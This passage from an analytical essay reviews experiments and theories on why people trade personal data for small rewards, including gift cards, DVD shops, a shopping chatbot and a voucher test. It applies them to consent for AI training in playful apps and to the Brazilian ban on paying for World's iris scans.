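Of the women who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 per cent kept it, turning down $2 for their purchase data. Among those who started with neither card, 42.2 per cent chose the anonymous card when its description came first and 26.7 per cent when it came second. Only 9.7 per cent of the women who started with the identified card gave up $2 to become anonymous. The effect of the starting card was very unlikely to be due to chance, while the effect of the order of the descriptions was only marginally significant.

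To check whether the women were paying attention, Acquisti and colleagues offered another group a choice between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one, and 95.7 per cent took the anonymous card, which was better in both respects. In the main experiment, shoppers who chose the $10 anonymous card gave reasons such as "Didn't want to be linked", while those who chose the $12 identified card mostly mentioned the extra money.

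To compare the two prices, the researchers assumed that each woman valued her privacy at either nothing or $2. The average willingness to accept was then 0.52 × $2, or about $1.04, and the average willingness to pay was about $0.19. The ratio is 5.47, well above the average of 2.92 that an earlier review found for ordinary private goods. The assumption is crude because the experiment did not establish whether a woman who refused $2 would have taken $3, so the raw difference between 52 and 10 per cent is better evidence than the ratio.

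*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019), a later survey of 2,416 Americans, found an even larger gap. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 to allow access to it. These answers were hypothetical, whereas the shoppers in Pittsburgh made a real choice with $2 at stake.

When a playful app keeps users' photos out of training until they agree, its users are like the shopper holding the anonymous card. Users who have to find a switch to keep their photos out resemble the shopper holding the identified card, though flipping the switch takes a little effort rather than $2.

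### Two DVD shops and a talkative shopping assistant

The gift-card shoppers gave up data about future purchases, and they could avoid buying anything revealing. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012) asked for facts that people already had reason to keep private. They invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two online shops, "SilverDisc Frankfurt" and "SilverDisc Cologne". The retailer was real, but the researchers had invented the two branches with its permission.

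Both branches required the buyer's name, postal address and email address. Frankfurt also required date of birth and monthly income, while Cologne asked instead for year of birth and favourite colour. Students could easily compare the order forms, which lay side by side. They paid with their own money, less a €7 subsidy, and their data actually went to the retailer and to Amazon, which handled the orders.

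When the Frankfurt store was €1 cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. The researchers then ran the experiment with equal prices to see how many people would take extra privacy if it cost nothing. The Frankfurt store sold 15 DVDs and the Cologne store sold 17.

The even split is the more surprising result because, in a questionnaire after the shopping, 75 per cent of participants reported a very strong interest in data protection. When prices were equal, 15 participants bought from Frankfurt, the more intrusive shop. Of these, 8 were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and all 13 whose satisfaction the researchers could classify were dissatisfied with the shop's handling of privacy.

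However, only 74 of the 225 students bought anything, and just 32 bought at equal prices. With so few buyers, an even split could easily hide a modest preference for the more private shop. The two shops were also branches of the same company, so a student might reasonably have thought it made little difference which one had their details.

Other shopping experiments have found people willing to pay a little more for privacy. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, one of the DVD researchers describes a 2007 Carnegie Mellon study in which participants paid about $0.60 extra to buy from a privacy-friendly retailer when a search engine displayed a prominent privacy rating beside each shop. Acquisti and colleagues, citing the later published version, report that the premium disappeared when the privacy information was not prominent. Most apps present themselves more like the shops in the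 Berlin experiment, where the order forms showed what each shop required but not that one was better for privacy.

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) describes a Berlin experiment from December 2000 in which volunteers shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket with help from Luci, an animated chatbot. Participants could win the right to buy at a 60 per cent discount. Luci offered 56 multiple-choice questions and used the answers to rank the products.

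Many questions were sensible, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others had little to do with buying a camera, such as how photogenic or conceited shoppers considered themselves. Each question had a "no answer" button. Before shopping, participants signed a privacy statement. One version said a reputable but unnamed company would receive the data and listed the shopper's rights under European law. The harsher version said the data would go to an anonymous entity and the researchers did not know how it would use them.

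The researchers sorted the 171 people in the analysis into four groups by their answers to an earlier questionnaire. The most concerned group, the "privacy fundamentalists", made up 30 per cent of the sample and answered 86 per cent of Luci's questions. The least concerned group answered only about 10 percentage points more. The harsher privacy statement, whose terms few people would find attractive, made no detectable difference to how much people told Luci.

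Spiekermann and colleagues also let participants enter their home address before the questions began, without giving them a reason to. Between 35 and 40 per cent did. Here, though, people's stated attitudes did predict their behaviour. When the figures for both privacy statements are combined, 27 of the 42 least concerned participants gave their address, compared with 13 of the 50 fundamentalists.

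Concern for privacy had a clear effect when the computer simply asked for an address, but a much weaker one during a helpful conversation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because many of the questions were harmless and answering them led to better recommendations. The researchers had also told participants that the search engine would not work properly without truthful answers.

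### A survey that looks like a joke

*Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) came closer than those experiments to a playful app, because it tested whether a frivolous setting makes people more forthcoming. The title refers to the way travellers sometimes confide in a stranger they will never meet again.

The first of their four experiments varied only how they asked the questions. In a survey called "Test Your Ethics" on a New York Times blog, they asked some of the 890 participants directly whether they had done things such as cheating on their taxes. Others rated how unethical each act was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they hadn't, which made the admission almost incidental. On the intrusive questions, the average admission rate was 19 per cent with direct questions and 24 per cent with indirect ones. For tax cheating, it rose from 12.9 to 21.7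 per cent. The method made no significant difference on tame questions, which suggests that indirect questions made people less cautious and not just more willing to tick boxes.

The second experiment varied the look of the survey. At Carnegie Mellon, 200 students answered 15 intrusive questions about sex, drugs and dishonesty in return for a candy bar. One version carried the university's crest and the title "Carnegie Mellon University Executive Council Survey on Ethical Behaviors". Another had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red letters, and a third was plain.

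Students admitted to an average of 28 per cent of the behaviours on the devil page, 21 per cent on the plain page and 17 per cent on the official one. For example, 45 per cent of those on the devil page said they had tried to peek at someone else's email, compared with 29 per cent on the official page. Students disclosed more on the devil page even though a separate group of 30 students, who had looked at both designs, judged it much less secure.

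However, students were no more willing to identify themselves on the devil page than on the official page. About 38 per cent left an email address on each, compared with 19 per cent on the plain page. A joky design may lead people to disclose more without making them more willing to attach their names to what they say.

In the third experiment, students who saw the devil page again made more admissions in response to intrusive questions, 33 per cent against 26, but the page made no difference to tame ones. Those who saw the devil rated the questions as slightly less intrusive but did not think the behaviours any "cooler", which counts against the theory that the page merely encouraged bragging.

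The fourth experiment is the most useful for designing a consent screen. Before the survey, some of the 769 participants had to spot phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords, while the others had to identify endangered fish. Among those who identified fish, the devil page drew more admissions than the official page, 33 per cent against 29. Among those who did the phishing task, the difference disappeared. Thinking about a privacy threat beforehand seems to have cancelled the effect of the design.

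The pattern is convincing, but the effect of the page's design shrank from 11 percentage points to 7 and then to 4 across the three experiments that tested it. The last estimate comes from the largest sample and may be the most reliable. John and colleagues also could not check whether any confession was true, though students who saw the devil page in the second experiment reported less temptation to deny things they had done.

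Reassuring controls can also lead people to disclose more. Brandimarte (2010) reports three survey experiments in which students with more control over the publication of their answers were more willing to disclose sensitive information, even when strangers were at least as likely to see and use it. A settings page in a photo app could have the same effect if it lets users decide who sees a portrait but not what the company does with the original.

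*Evaluating User Experience and Data Quality in Gamified Data Collection* (2024) describes a game that collected face images for gaze estimation, in which software learns to work out where someone is looking. The players were aged 18 to 79, and most reacted well to the game. Although they had received an explanation and given their consent, a few still expressed concern about researchers using their face images. The researchers thought it quite likely that showing players a text was not enough to make them understand how their data would be used. The study had no non-game version for comparison, so it can't show whether the fun made anyone more willing to take part.

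### How far the results apply to playful apps

Most of these experiments recruited students from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and universities in Berlin. The main exceptions were the mall shoppers and the New York Times readers. MIT undergraduates probably know more about technology than the average user of a cartoon filter, and some may have thought harder about the risks. Few participants were children or older people, who also use these apps.

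Most of the data were also not very sensitive. A favourite colour reveals little, a student's monthly income soon goes out of date, and a shopper can avoid buying anything embarrassing with an identified gift card. The confessions in *Strangers on a Plane* were certainly sensitive, but the participants chose them one by one. A selfie records a face, which is harder to change, and the person who uploads it may not know what software can extract from it.

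Trust may also have led people to disclose more. The MIT students gave their friends' addresses to a project at their own university, and the gift-card shoppers were dealing with polite researchers who had just called them by name. Participants could reasonably expect a university to behave better than an unknown app developer. Spiekermann and colleagues tried to remove this trust by keeping their distance from participants and telling them that the data would go to an outside company, but people still answered most of the questions.

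The biggest gap in the wallet, gift-card, DVD, chatbot and confession experiments is that none of them asked people to agree to AI training. The harsher privacy statement in the chatbot experiment came closest, since participants signed it knowing that nobody could tell them what would happen to their answers. But accepting an unknown use is different from accepting a known one. Some people who would accept "further use" might refuse to let a company train a face-recognition model on their photo, while others might be happy to help.

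The experiments also recorded what data people gave away more carefully than what they expected to happen to it. A better test for playful apps would give two groups the same photo filter, but tell only one group plainly, before the upload, that their pictures will train a model. The researchers would then ask both groups what they thought they had agreed to.

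## What those choices reveal: the privacy calculus and its rivals

Researchers disagree about why people disclose personal information, and the answer affects what those disclosures show about how much people value privacy. On one reading, someone who gives a shop their monthly income to save a euro values keeping the figure private at less than a euro. A company could reason in the same way about its training corpus, concluding that the millions of people who gave their photos in return for a cartoon were content with the deal.

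### The privacy calculus

The *privacy calculus* is the theory that people disclose data when they expect the benefit to outweigh the loss of privacy. *Research on the "Privacy Paradox" behaviors of online users* places it among the early explanations of the paradox, which assumed that people are rational actors. On this theory, people can worry about privacy and still disclose their data without being inconsistent.

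The theory can be written as a rule. Disclose if

*B* > *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *B* is the value of the reward. Each possible use of the data has a probability *p* of harming the person, and *h* is the size of that harm in money. The expected cost of a use is *p* times *h*, and the expected cost of disclosing is the sum of these costs over all the uses.

Suppose a cartoon portrait is worth $1 to a user, and the only risk is that a fraudster gets the photo and costs the user $500. The trade breaks even if the probability of fraud is 1 ÷ 500, or 0.2 per cent. If the probability is 0.01 per cent, the expected cost is 5 cents and the portrait is worth it, but at 5 per cent the expected cost is $25. A user who cannot tell 0.01 per cent from 5 per cent cannot work out whether to accept the trade. A real photo also has many possible uses, some not yet invented, so the user doesn't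 know how many possible costs to add up.

People seem to weigh costs and benefits roughly like this when the costs are easy to picture. Cofone cites an experiment in which people who thought their age or weight was undesirable asked for more money to reveal it. *Privacy paradox and privacy calculus* describes research in which users who saw more risk were less willing to disclose information, and those who saw more benefit were more willing.

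These findings support a modest version of the theory, in which perceived risks and benefits influence disclosure. They do not establish that people weigh total risks against total benefits, and some studies measure only risks or only benefits. *Privacy risk perception and privacy disclosure behavior among college students*, a survey of Chinese students, reported evidence of the privacy paradox and suggested that students put benefits first. The survey did not measure perceived benefits directly, a limitation stated in the paper, so this suggestion remains an interpretation.

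People may also weigh risks and benefits using wrong estimates. Cofone cites research in which over 70 per cent of people underestimated the probability of identity theft. The risks of model training are probably even harder to estimate, because a user who has never thought about them leaves them out of the calculation.

*The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) offers a little evidence that people overlook AI in the apps they use. It analysed 1.48 million reviews of 422 apps and found that only 11.9 per cent of the reviews mentioned AI, although 47.4 per cent of the apps had AI features. But more than half the apps had no AI to mention, and someone who knows that a photo editor uses AI may still choose to write about something else, such as its adverts.

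### Taking the choices at face value

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which they show through their choices. Anyone who trusts choices more than surveys can read the experiments on small rewards as evidence that people don't value privacy much.

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) collects several examples of this reasoning. The law professor James Cooper argues that a survey can show only that privacy has some value, whereas policymakers need to know what people would swap for it. Omri Ben-Shahar, another law professor, calls the exchange of data for free services a "Grand Bargain" and thinks most people don't mind making it. A Mercatus Center paper notes that critics of privacy regulation use the same presumption to argue that rules limiting such exchanges overvalue privacy.

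If these writers are right, people who understand the trade should keep making it, and some evidence suggests they do. Solove cites a 2019 study of app downloads whose participants had technical backgrounds and understood privacy intrusions better than average, but were still unwilling to pay for privacy. In a study of Gmail by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, respondents rated automated email scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness on average. Only about 35 per cent would have paid for a version without it, and the median amount among them was $15 a year.

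Such results are hard to explain if people disclose data only out of ignorance. But a refusal to pay for privacy is weak evidence that people are content without it. They may think they are already entitled to email that no one else reads, and object to paying for it. The value people put on privacy also depends on how researchers ask, as in the gift-card experiment, so it is hard to say which answer reflects their true preference.

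More fundamentally, a choice reveals a preference only between the options as the chooser understood them. Someone who uploads a selfie to get a cartoon, believing the app will delete the photo within the hour, has shown that they prefer that exchange to no cartoon, but not whether they would accept the photo being used to train a model.

### General worries and particular choices

Solove rejects the revealed-preference argument, but also thinks its usual opponents concede too much by accepting that behaviour conflicts with attitudes and blaming biases or manipulative design. According to Solove, there is no conflict to explain, because surveys typically measure how much people value privacy in general, while experiments record whether they thought it risky to give a particular piece of data to a particular recipient on one occasion.

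A shopper might sell their address to a retailer for a dollar, expecting nothing worse than catalogues. The same shopper would not sell it to a stalker for a dollar, so the sale does not show how much they value the address, let alone privacy. People can also disclose information and still value having the choice, or care about privacy for the sake of others who need it more.

Solove supports the point with Zeynep Tufekci's research on social media profiles. Many participants listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation but were more protective of their phone numbers and addresses. This makes sense if they were considering who might call or turn up, not just how sensitive the information was. The odds of giving a phone number were three times as high for men as for women, which Solove attributes to women's wish to avoid unwanted attention.

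If Solove is right, people's general concern about privacy should only weakly predict what they disclose in a particular situation, and the mixed findings reviewed in the article are consistent with that. Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross found little or no relation between people's privacy attitudes and the information they gave on Facebook in 2006. Researchers at the University of Madeira also found little correlation between concern about privacy on Facebook and what people posted there. But danah boyd and Eszter Hargittai found that most of the young adult Facebook users they studied had done something to manage their privacy settings. In a trust game run by Kirsten Martin, people were less willing to deal with a partner whose advertising violated privacy, even when doing so would have paid better.

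Solove also notes that an earlier review listed more than ten studies from 2008 to 2014 that challenged the privacy paradox. But the number of studies doesn't measure how strongly concern about privacy is linked to sharing, and a one-off survey cannot establish whether someone who becomes more worried then shares less.

Solove's distinction between general and particular questions fits the MIT pizza offer well but the Berlin DVD shops less well. Solove suggests that buyers may have seen little risk in telling a shop their income, because European law limited what the shop could do with it. But most of those who chose the more intrusive shop at equal prices were unhappy with how it handled privacy. Their complaint was about that particular transaction, so the distinction cannot explain it away.

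### Temptation or uncertainty

Two further explanations concern how people weigh the future. *Present bias* is the tendency to give too much weight to what happens immediately. Cofone's example is someone who plans to wash the pans straight after dinner, knowing they will be harder to clean later, but then leaves them. Similarly, a present-biased person might resolve on Monday not to give any more apps their photo, then upload one on Friday because they can have the cartoon in seconds.

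Cofone's rival explanation is *structural uncertainty*, which means that people don't know, and have no practical way to learn, how their data will be used and what harm may follow. People who face an unknown risk can look impatient or inconsistent without being either. Cofone illustrates this with a choice between $100 now and $150 in a year.

Suppose Sam thinks there is an even chance that the company promising the money will collapse within weeks, and that otherwise it is completely sound. The $150 is then worth $75 on average, so Sam takes the $100 today. Now suppose the company delays both payments by three months. Sam will receive either sum only if the company survives, so the $100 is worth $50 on average and the $150 is still worth $75. Sam now chooses the $150.

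Sam has only taken account of the risk, though an observer might think that Sam cannot resist immediate cash. If the company is still in business three months later, Sam knows that it is sound and sticks with the $150. A present-biased person in the same position would be tempted to change the plan and take the $100.

In privacy decisions, the uncertain event is a harm rather than a payment. Cofone argues that people compare a small, definite nuisance now, such as changing their settings, with a harm that may never happen. They give the harm little weight because they can't tell how likely or how serious it is.

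However, uncertainty on its own does not favour disclosure. If the user with the $1 portrait thinks probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average is about 2.5 per cent and the expected cost is $12.53, so the user should keep the photo. A cautious person might refuse any gamble with unknown odds. To explain why people disclose so readily, Cofone must also claim that they treat vague harms as small. That may well be true, but it makes their behaviour look less rational than Cofone suggests.

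Present bias and uncertainty also predict different reactions to being asked early. People who know they give in to temptation should want to *precommit*, or fix their choice in advance, as someone does by leaving their credit cards at home before going to a casino. They may pay to do so. People who know they lack information should instead pay to keep their options open until they learn more. Cofone used this difference to test the two explanations against each other.

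### Cofone's voucher experiment

Cofone recruited people across the United States through the survey company Qualtrics and obtained 357 valid responses. Participants answered a one-minute survey about their coffee habits, and Cofone offered them a choice of Starbucks vouchers in return. The voucher was worth $7 if they allowed their name and favourite drink to be published on a website, and $5 if they did not.

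Participants could choose at once, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website and choose then. Everyone would get their coffee voucher a week after that email, even if they had chosen at once.

There were three groups. The control group could choose at either time without penalty. In the second group, waiting cost $1, so people who waited would choose between $4 and $6. In the third, deciding immediately cost $1, so people could have $4 or $6 if they chose immediately and $5 or $7 if they waited.

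| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Put off the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) | 26 (21.8%) |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) | 17 (14.4%) |
| Deciding at once cost $1 (120 people) | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) | 73 (60.8%) |

Cofone counts the 14.4 per cent who paid $1 to wait as paying for flexibility, and the 10 per cent who paid $1 to lock in the private voucher as paying for precommitment. Cofone puts more weight on how people responded to the charges. Charging for an early decision raised the share who waited from 21.8 to 60.8 per cent, far more than chance would explain. Charging for waiting lowered it only to 14.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than precommitment, and that if they discount future privacy, they do so mainly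 because of uncertainty.

The gap between 14.4 and 10 per cent is the difference between 17 people and 12. If the two preferences were equally common, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about three experiments out of ten. Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small and that more data might make the relationship clearer.

The move towards waiting is large, but the money could also explain it. When deciding at once cost $1, people who cared about neither privacy nor flexibility and simply wanted the biggest voucher would have waited a week and taken the $7. The experiment cannot separate them from people who wanted to learn about the website.

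It is also unsurprising that the charge for waiting had less effect. Only 21.8 per cent of the control group waited, so a charge for waiting could lower that share by at most 21.8 percentage points, while a charge for deciding early could raise it by as much as 78. A better comparison would keep the vouchers the same and vary whether the email contained anything new, because people who wait for information should stop waiting when none is coming.

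Neither explanation fits some of the other choices well. Thirty-five people took the $6 voucher and agreed to disclosure when deciding at once cost $1, though they could have had $7 on the same terms by answering an email a week later. They may have wanted to get it over with, doubted the email would come, or not read the offer carefully. Since they agreed to disclosure, they weren't protecting their privacy from a moment of weakness.

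Including these 35 people, 47 of the 120 gave up $1 to decide early, compared with 17 of 118 who gave up $1 to decide late. In the control group, where waiting was free, 78 per cent decided at once. Cofone suggests that some people found it a nuisance to return to the choice. That is plausible, so some of the 12 people counted as precommitting to privacy may just have wanted to be done.

According to the appendix, the invitation promised a $6 or $9 gift card, and the control group's reminder repeated those amounts instead of $5 and $7. The reminder came too late to affect the choices in the table, but the invitation could have raised people's expectations.

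The experiment is also a weak test of temptation. People who do not realise they are prone to it won't pay to guard against it, so low demand for precommitment does not rule out substantial present bias. And the experiment offered participants nothing immediate. Cofone notes that the results are compatible with people being tempted to use an application that then collects their data. A photo filter that delivers its result in seconds is one such application.

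Cofone uses the findings to argue for clearer information about data uses and for a right to have data erased. There are good reasons for both, but this experiment adds only a little to them. It provides modest evidence that some people want to know more before they disclose, and very little evidence about how often people disclose because they are tempted instead.

### Resignation

People might also disclose information because they think refusing is pointless. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define *digital resignation* as the condition of people who want to control the information digital companies have about them but feel unable to. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, extend the idea from individuals to institutions,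 describing how people come to accept the accumulation of data as inevitable.

Resigned users can still be weighing benefits against harms, as the privacy calculus assumes. A user who believes a dozen companies already have their face will expect little extra harm from a thirteenth. A $1 portrait then easily outweighs that harm, even if the user would pay a great deal to get their face back from all of them. Accepting the small reward therefore doesn't show how much they value privacy overall.

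The best-known evidence comes from *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), which surveyed 1,506 American internet users by telephone. Ninety-one per cent disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. On average across three such statements about exchanging data for benefits, only 21 per cent accepted the idea of a trade-off. But 43 per cent said they would accept a supermarket's offer of discounts in return for recording their purchases.

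Of those who accepted the discount, 57 per cent were resigned, while 32 per cent supported trade-offs in principle. Turow and colleagues conclude that people who give up their data are more likely to do so while resigned than because they have weighed costs and benefits. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats each acceptance as approval.

It is less clear that resignation causes people to accept. Turow and colleagues found that more than half of all respondents were resigned, about the same share as among those who took the discount. They also found no statistical relationship between resignation and whether people accepted or rejected the various discounts.

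Support for trade-offs, by contrast, does seem to make a difference. Supporters made up 21 per cent of the sample but 32 per cent of those who accepted the discount, which implies that about two-thirds of supporters accepted it, compared with 37 per cent of everyone else. So attitudes did help predict answers when the attitude and the offer were about the same sort of exchange, as Solove would expect. The discount was hypothetical, though, and it is easier to tell an interviewer you would share your shopping history than to share it.

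Survey respondents who knew more about marketing practices were also more likely to accept discounts and more likely to be resigned, so better information may not make people more protective. Many others were mistaken, including the 49 per cent who believed that a supermarket legally needs a customer's permission to sell information about their food purchases.

In *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) argue that consent requires people to understand what companies do with data and to believe that they can control it. Their 2022 survey of 2,014 American adults included 17 true-or-false statements about data practices and policies. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent knew that a website can collect information about visitors who have not registered, but only 52 per cent knew that a company can tell when someone opens its email. The researchers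 conclude that informed consent at scale is a myth.

Their knowledge test is broad, so a person could fail much of it and still understand a clear notice in one app. For example, someone who does not know how smart televisions target advertising may still understand that Quick, Draw! adds doodles to a public dataset.

### What the explanations imply about valid consent

Step 4 of the argument against relying on consent is that people who agree in playful apps are usually not informed enough or free enough, or have not agreed to the use in question. The explanations are relevant to different parts of that claim.

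The revealed-preference argument would refute step 4 if users knew about the training and went ahead, but it cannot establish that they knew. A company that wants to use the argument therefore has to show what users understood when they tapped "agree", and the number of taps is not evidence of that.

Present bias gives step 4 only limited support. People who order a second dessert against their better judgement have still consented to buy it. Temptation is a stronger objection when the designer creates it deliberately, for instance by showing users a blurred preview of their portrait and asking for permission to train on their data before showing the clear version. Even then, the usual remedy would be a pause or a more protective default, and many users who had time to think would probably still say yes.

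How much resignation undermines free agreement depends on the app. A user can easily do without a cartoon portrait, so a general feeling of helplessness does not make that agreement forced. But if an app has a switch that turns training off and users leave it alone because they assume it does nothing, their inaction is poor evidence that they agree to the training. A company that encouraged this assumption, by hiding the switch or moving it repeatedly, can hardly rely on that inaction.

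Solove's argument implies that companies cannot infer from a tap that users don't value privacy, and that critics cannot infer from a survey showing widespread concern about privacy that users objected to training on their selfies. Some people who worry a great deal about government surveillance may not mind a company using their selfies to improve a filter.

Structural uncertainty is the strongest support for step 4, but it matters what people are uncertain about. People can give valid consent without knowing the odds, as long as they know what kind of use they are agreeing to and its main risks. For example, a user who accepts an unknown risk of a leak can still validly consent to a company training its portrait filter on their photo, but they have not agreed to the training if they don't know it will take place.

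This also limits Chomanski and Lauwaert's defence of people who choose not to read privacy policies. People can choose to decline information only if it is available. If a policy mentions only "service improvement" or "partners", a user who reads every word will still not learn whether their face will train a portrait filter or a face-recognition system, so skipping the policy cannot count as a decision to do without that information.

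## Whether a reward undermines free choice

For consent to be valid, users must agree freely, even if they know exactly what a company will do with their data. Companies usually offer something in return for data, such as a cartoon, a game or money, and regulators in several countries suspect that money especially undermines consent. Medical researchers have debated the same concern for decades because they pay volunteers to take part in risky studies, and their debate provides useful definitions.

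### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

The *Belmont Report*, a US government commission's 1979 guide to the ethics of research on people, distinguishes two ways of undermining consent. *Coercion* is threatening someone with harm to make them comply. *Undue inducement*, which the report calls undue influence, is offering someone an excessive or improper reward to make them comply.

An offer is not normally a threat, because people who turn it down are no worse off than before. On the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they have a right to be, and giving in is their only reasonable choice. A company that offers a poor person money for their data does not coerce them in this sense, because the offer adds to their choices, even if poverty leaves them with few good ones.

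*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone, and Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that it can happen even when both sides agree and gain. A tow truck owner who charges a driver stuck in a blizzard ten times the usual price exploits them, even though the driver would rather pay than spend the night in the car. Wertheimer considered a price fair if it was roughly what a competitive market would have produced.

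A company should pay people less to correct undue inducement, but usually more to correct exploitation.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks most worries about undue inducement in research are confused. In *Undue Inducement: Nonsense on Stilts?* (2005), he argued that an inducement is undue only if it offers a desirable good, is so large that it is hard to resist, leads the person to judge badly, and through that bad judgement exposes them to a serious risk of harm. The first two conditions could describe any well-paid job. The fourth should never hold in properly approved research, because an ethics committee has to reject unreasonably risky studies before anyone volunteers, so he concludes that generous pay does no harm if the risks are reasonable.

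Emanuel's argument is convincing for approved research, but it gives app companies little support. No ethics committee reviews a photo filter before its launch, so a company that uses the argument would first have to show that the risks to its users are reasonable.

### Why small and large rewards both look suspicious

A cartoon portrait seems too trivial a reward to overpower anyone's will, but critics suspect that large payments can. If both views are right, a company could improve its users' consent by paying them less, even though paying people less would normally seem to treat them worse.

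The puzzle goes away once we object to the two kinds of reward for different reasons. A trivial reward rarely makes anyone less free. In the experiments on small rewards, many people gave up data for nothing, so a reward cannot have pressured them into it. But a trivial reward makes the whole exchange look trivial, so users don't stop to ask what they are giving away. Critics of a face filter should therefore object to missing information, not bribery.

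A large payment gives people a reason to stop and think. In *Informative inducement* (2010), Cynthia Cryder and colleagues found that people took higher pay for joining a study as a sign of greater risk, and spent longer looking at information about the risks. The extra attention helps only if honest information is available.

Whether a reward is large also depends on who receives it. In São Paulo, the identity project World paid people about 600 reais for an iris scan, which was then roughly two-fifths of Brazil's monthly minimum wage. A well-paid engineer could ignore such an offer much more easily than someone behind on the rent. A better test than need is whether the person, thinking calmly about the risks, would still consider the exchange worthwhile, because someone who needs the money can still make a good decision.

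### World's iris scans in Brazil

World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people a digital credential, the World ID, to prove online that they are human. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with the Orb, a metal ball containing cameras. The project offered payment from early on. MIT Technology Review reporters, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*, found its representatives in two dozen countries, mostly developing ones, offering cash, AirPods and promises of future wealth while revealing little about their intentions.

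The project relaunched in Brazil in November 2024, and by February at least 400,000 São Paulo residents had agreed to a scan, according to company figures reported in *I sold my iris; now what?* (Ferreira and do Carmo, 2025). The company paid in its own cryptocurrency, part right after the scan and the rest monthly over a year.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began an inspection that same November. On 24 January 2025 it announced that Tools for Humanity could no longer pay people for iris scans, in cryptocurrency or any other form. Brazilian law requires consent to be "free, informed [and] unequivocal" (The Record, *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens*), and the ANPD thought the payments threatened free consent, especially for vulnerable people.

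The authority's directors gave fuller reasons in written votes. In *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, Sabbat (2025) quotes a colleague, Miriam Wimmer, who argued that the money was often people's main or only reason for agreeing, so they gave little thought to the risks or even the purpose of the scan. She also argued that the more financial pressure someone was under, the more the offer compromised their choice. Sabbat added that the company had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying areas with many low-income passers-by. The directors also doubted that people were properly informed, since many did not seem to know that the company was creating a global digital identity for them.

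Tools for Humanity tried three times to get around the ban.

- **January.** An ordinary appeal suspended the ban until 10 February, when the directors rejected it.
- **March.** The company proposed to move the payment into a separate mini-app and release it gradually as people used the service. It also wanted to stop relying on consent and rely instead on a legal provision about preventing fraud. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, replied that the directors had told the company to stop paying, and that extra steps between the scan and the money did not count as stopping.
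- **May.** The company proposed to pay nothing for a person's own scan, but to reward members whose friends then came for one. The ANPD's technical staff found this acceptable. The directors did not, and they upheld the ban on 6 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*.

In March, the company tried to stop relying on consent while the ANPD was still examining whether that consent was valid. Miola pointed out that people who consent can later withdraw, a right they might lose under another legal basis. A company that asks people for consent and later decides it never needed it has changed the terms on which they joined.

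The technical staff were partly right about the referral scheme, since nobody would have received money for their own scan. But new members could have started inviting friends 24 hours later, so the scan would still have given them a way to earn money. Sabbat was probably right that the scheme changed the form of the inducement more than its substance.

The ANPD banned payment for the scans as a precaution but never banned the scans themselves. Miola stressed that the authority might still conclude that the consent was valid.

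### The company's reply and the participants' accounts

Tools for Humanity blamed inaccurate reports and social media posts for misleading the ANPD, and insisted that there was "absolutely no exchange of money or tokens" when someone verified their World ID, in a response quoted in Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*. On this account, the tokens were a benefit open to members of the network and the scan only made someone a member, a distinction that few people queuing for a scan would have noticed.

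Participants spoke openly about the money. Gisele, who went with her two daughters, told Ferreira and do Carmo that "most people do it for the money", but she had researched the project beforehand and felt comfortable with it. Débora, 51, saw a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency. Her son Bruno, 26, saw nothing taboo in the scan, since banks and phones already use face and iris recognition. A woman of about 60 in Heliópolis, one of the city's largest favelas, also took part for the payment, but had no idea what the company did. (The reporters changed participants' names.)

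The interviews show that being paid and being misled are separate problems, though there are too few of them to show what 400,000 people were thinking. Gisele and Débora acted for money, as most people do when they go to work, and on Emanuel's account their consent is in doubt only if the money led them to misjudge a serious risk. The woman in Heliópolis has a much stronger complaint, because nobody made sure she knew what she was agreeing to. That would have been just as bad if the company had paid her nothing.

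The ANPD's worry about information therefore seems better founded than its worry about freedom. Still, it was reasonable to stop the payments first and study the risks afterwards, because people can't replace an iris and the scans had already begun.

### Later action in Brazil and other countries

In April 2026 a São Paulo city council inquiry unanimously approved a report on the project. It found failures in how the company obtained consent and concluded that participants had not received enough information about the risks, according to Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris aprova relatório final e aponta irregularidades em coletas* (2026).

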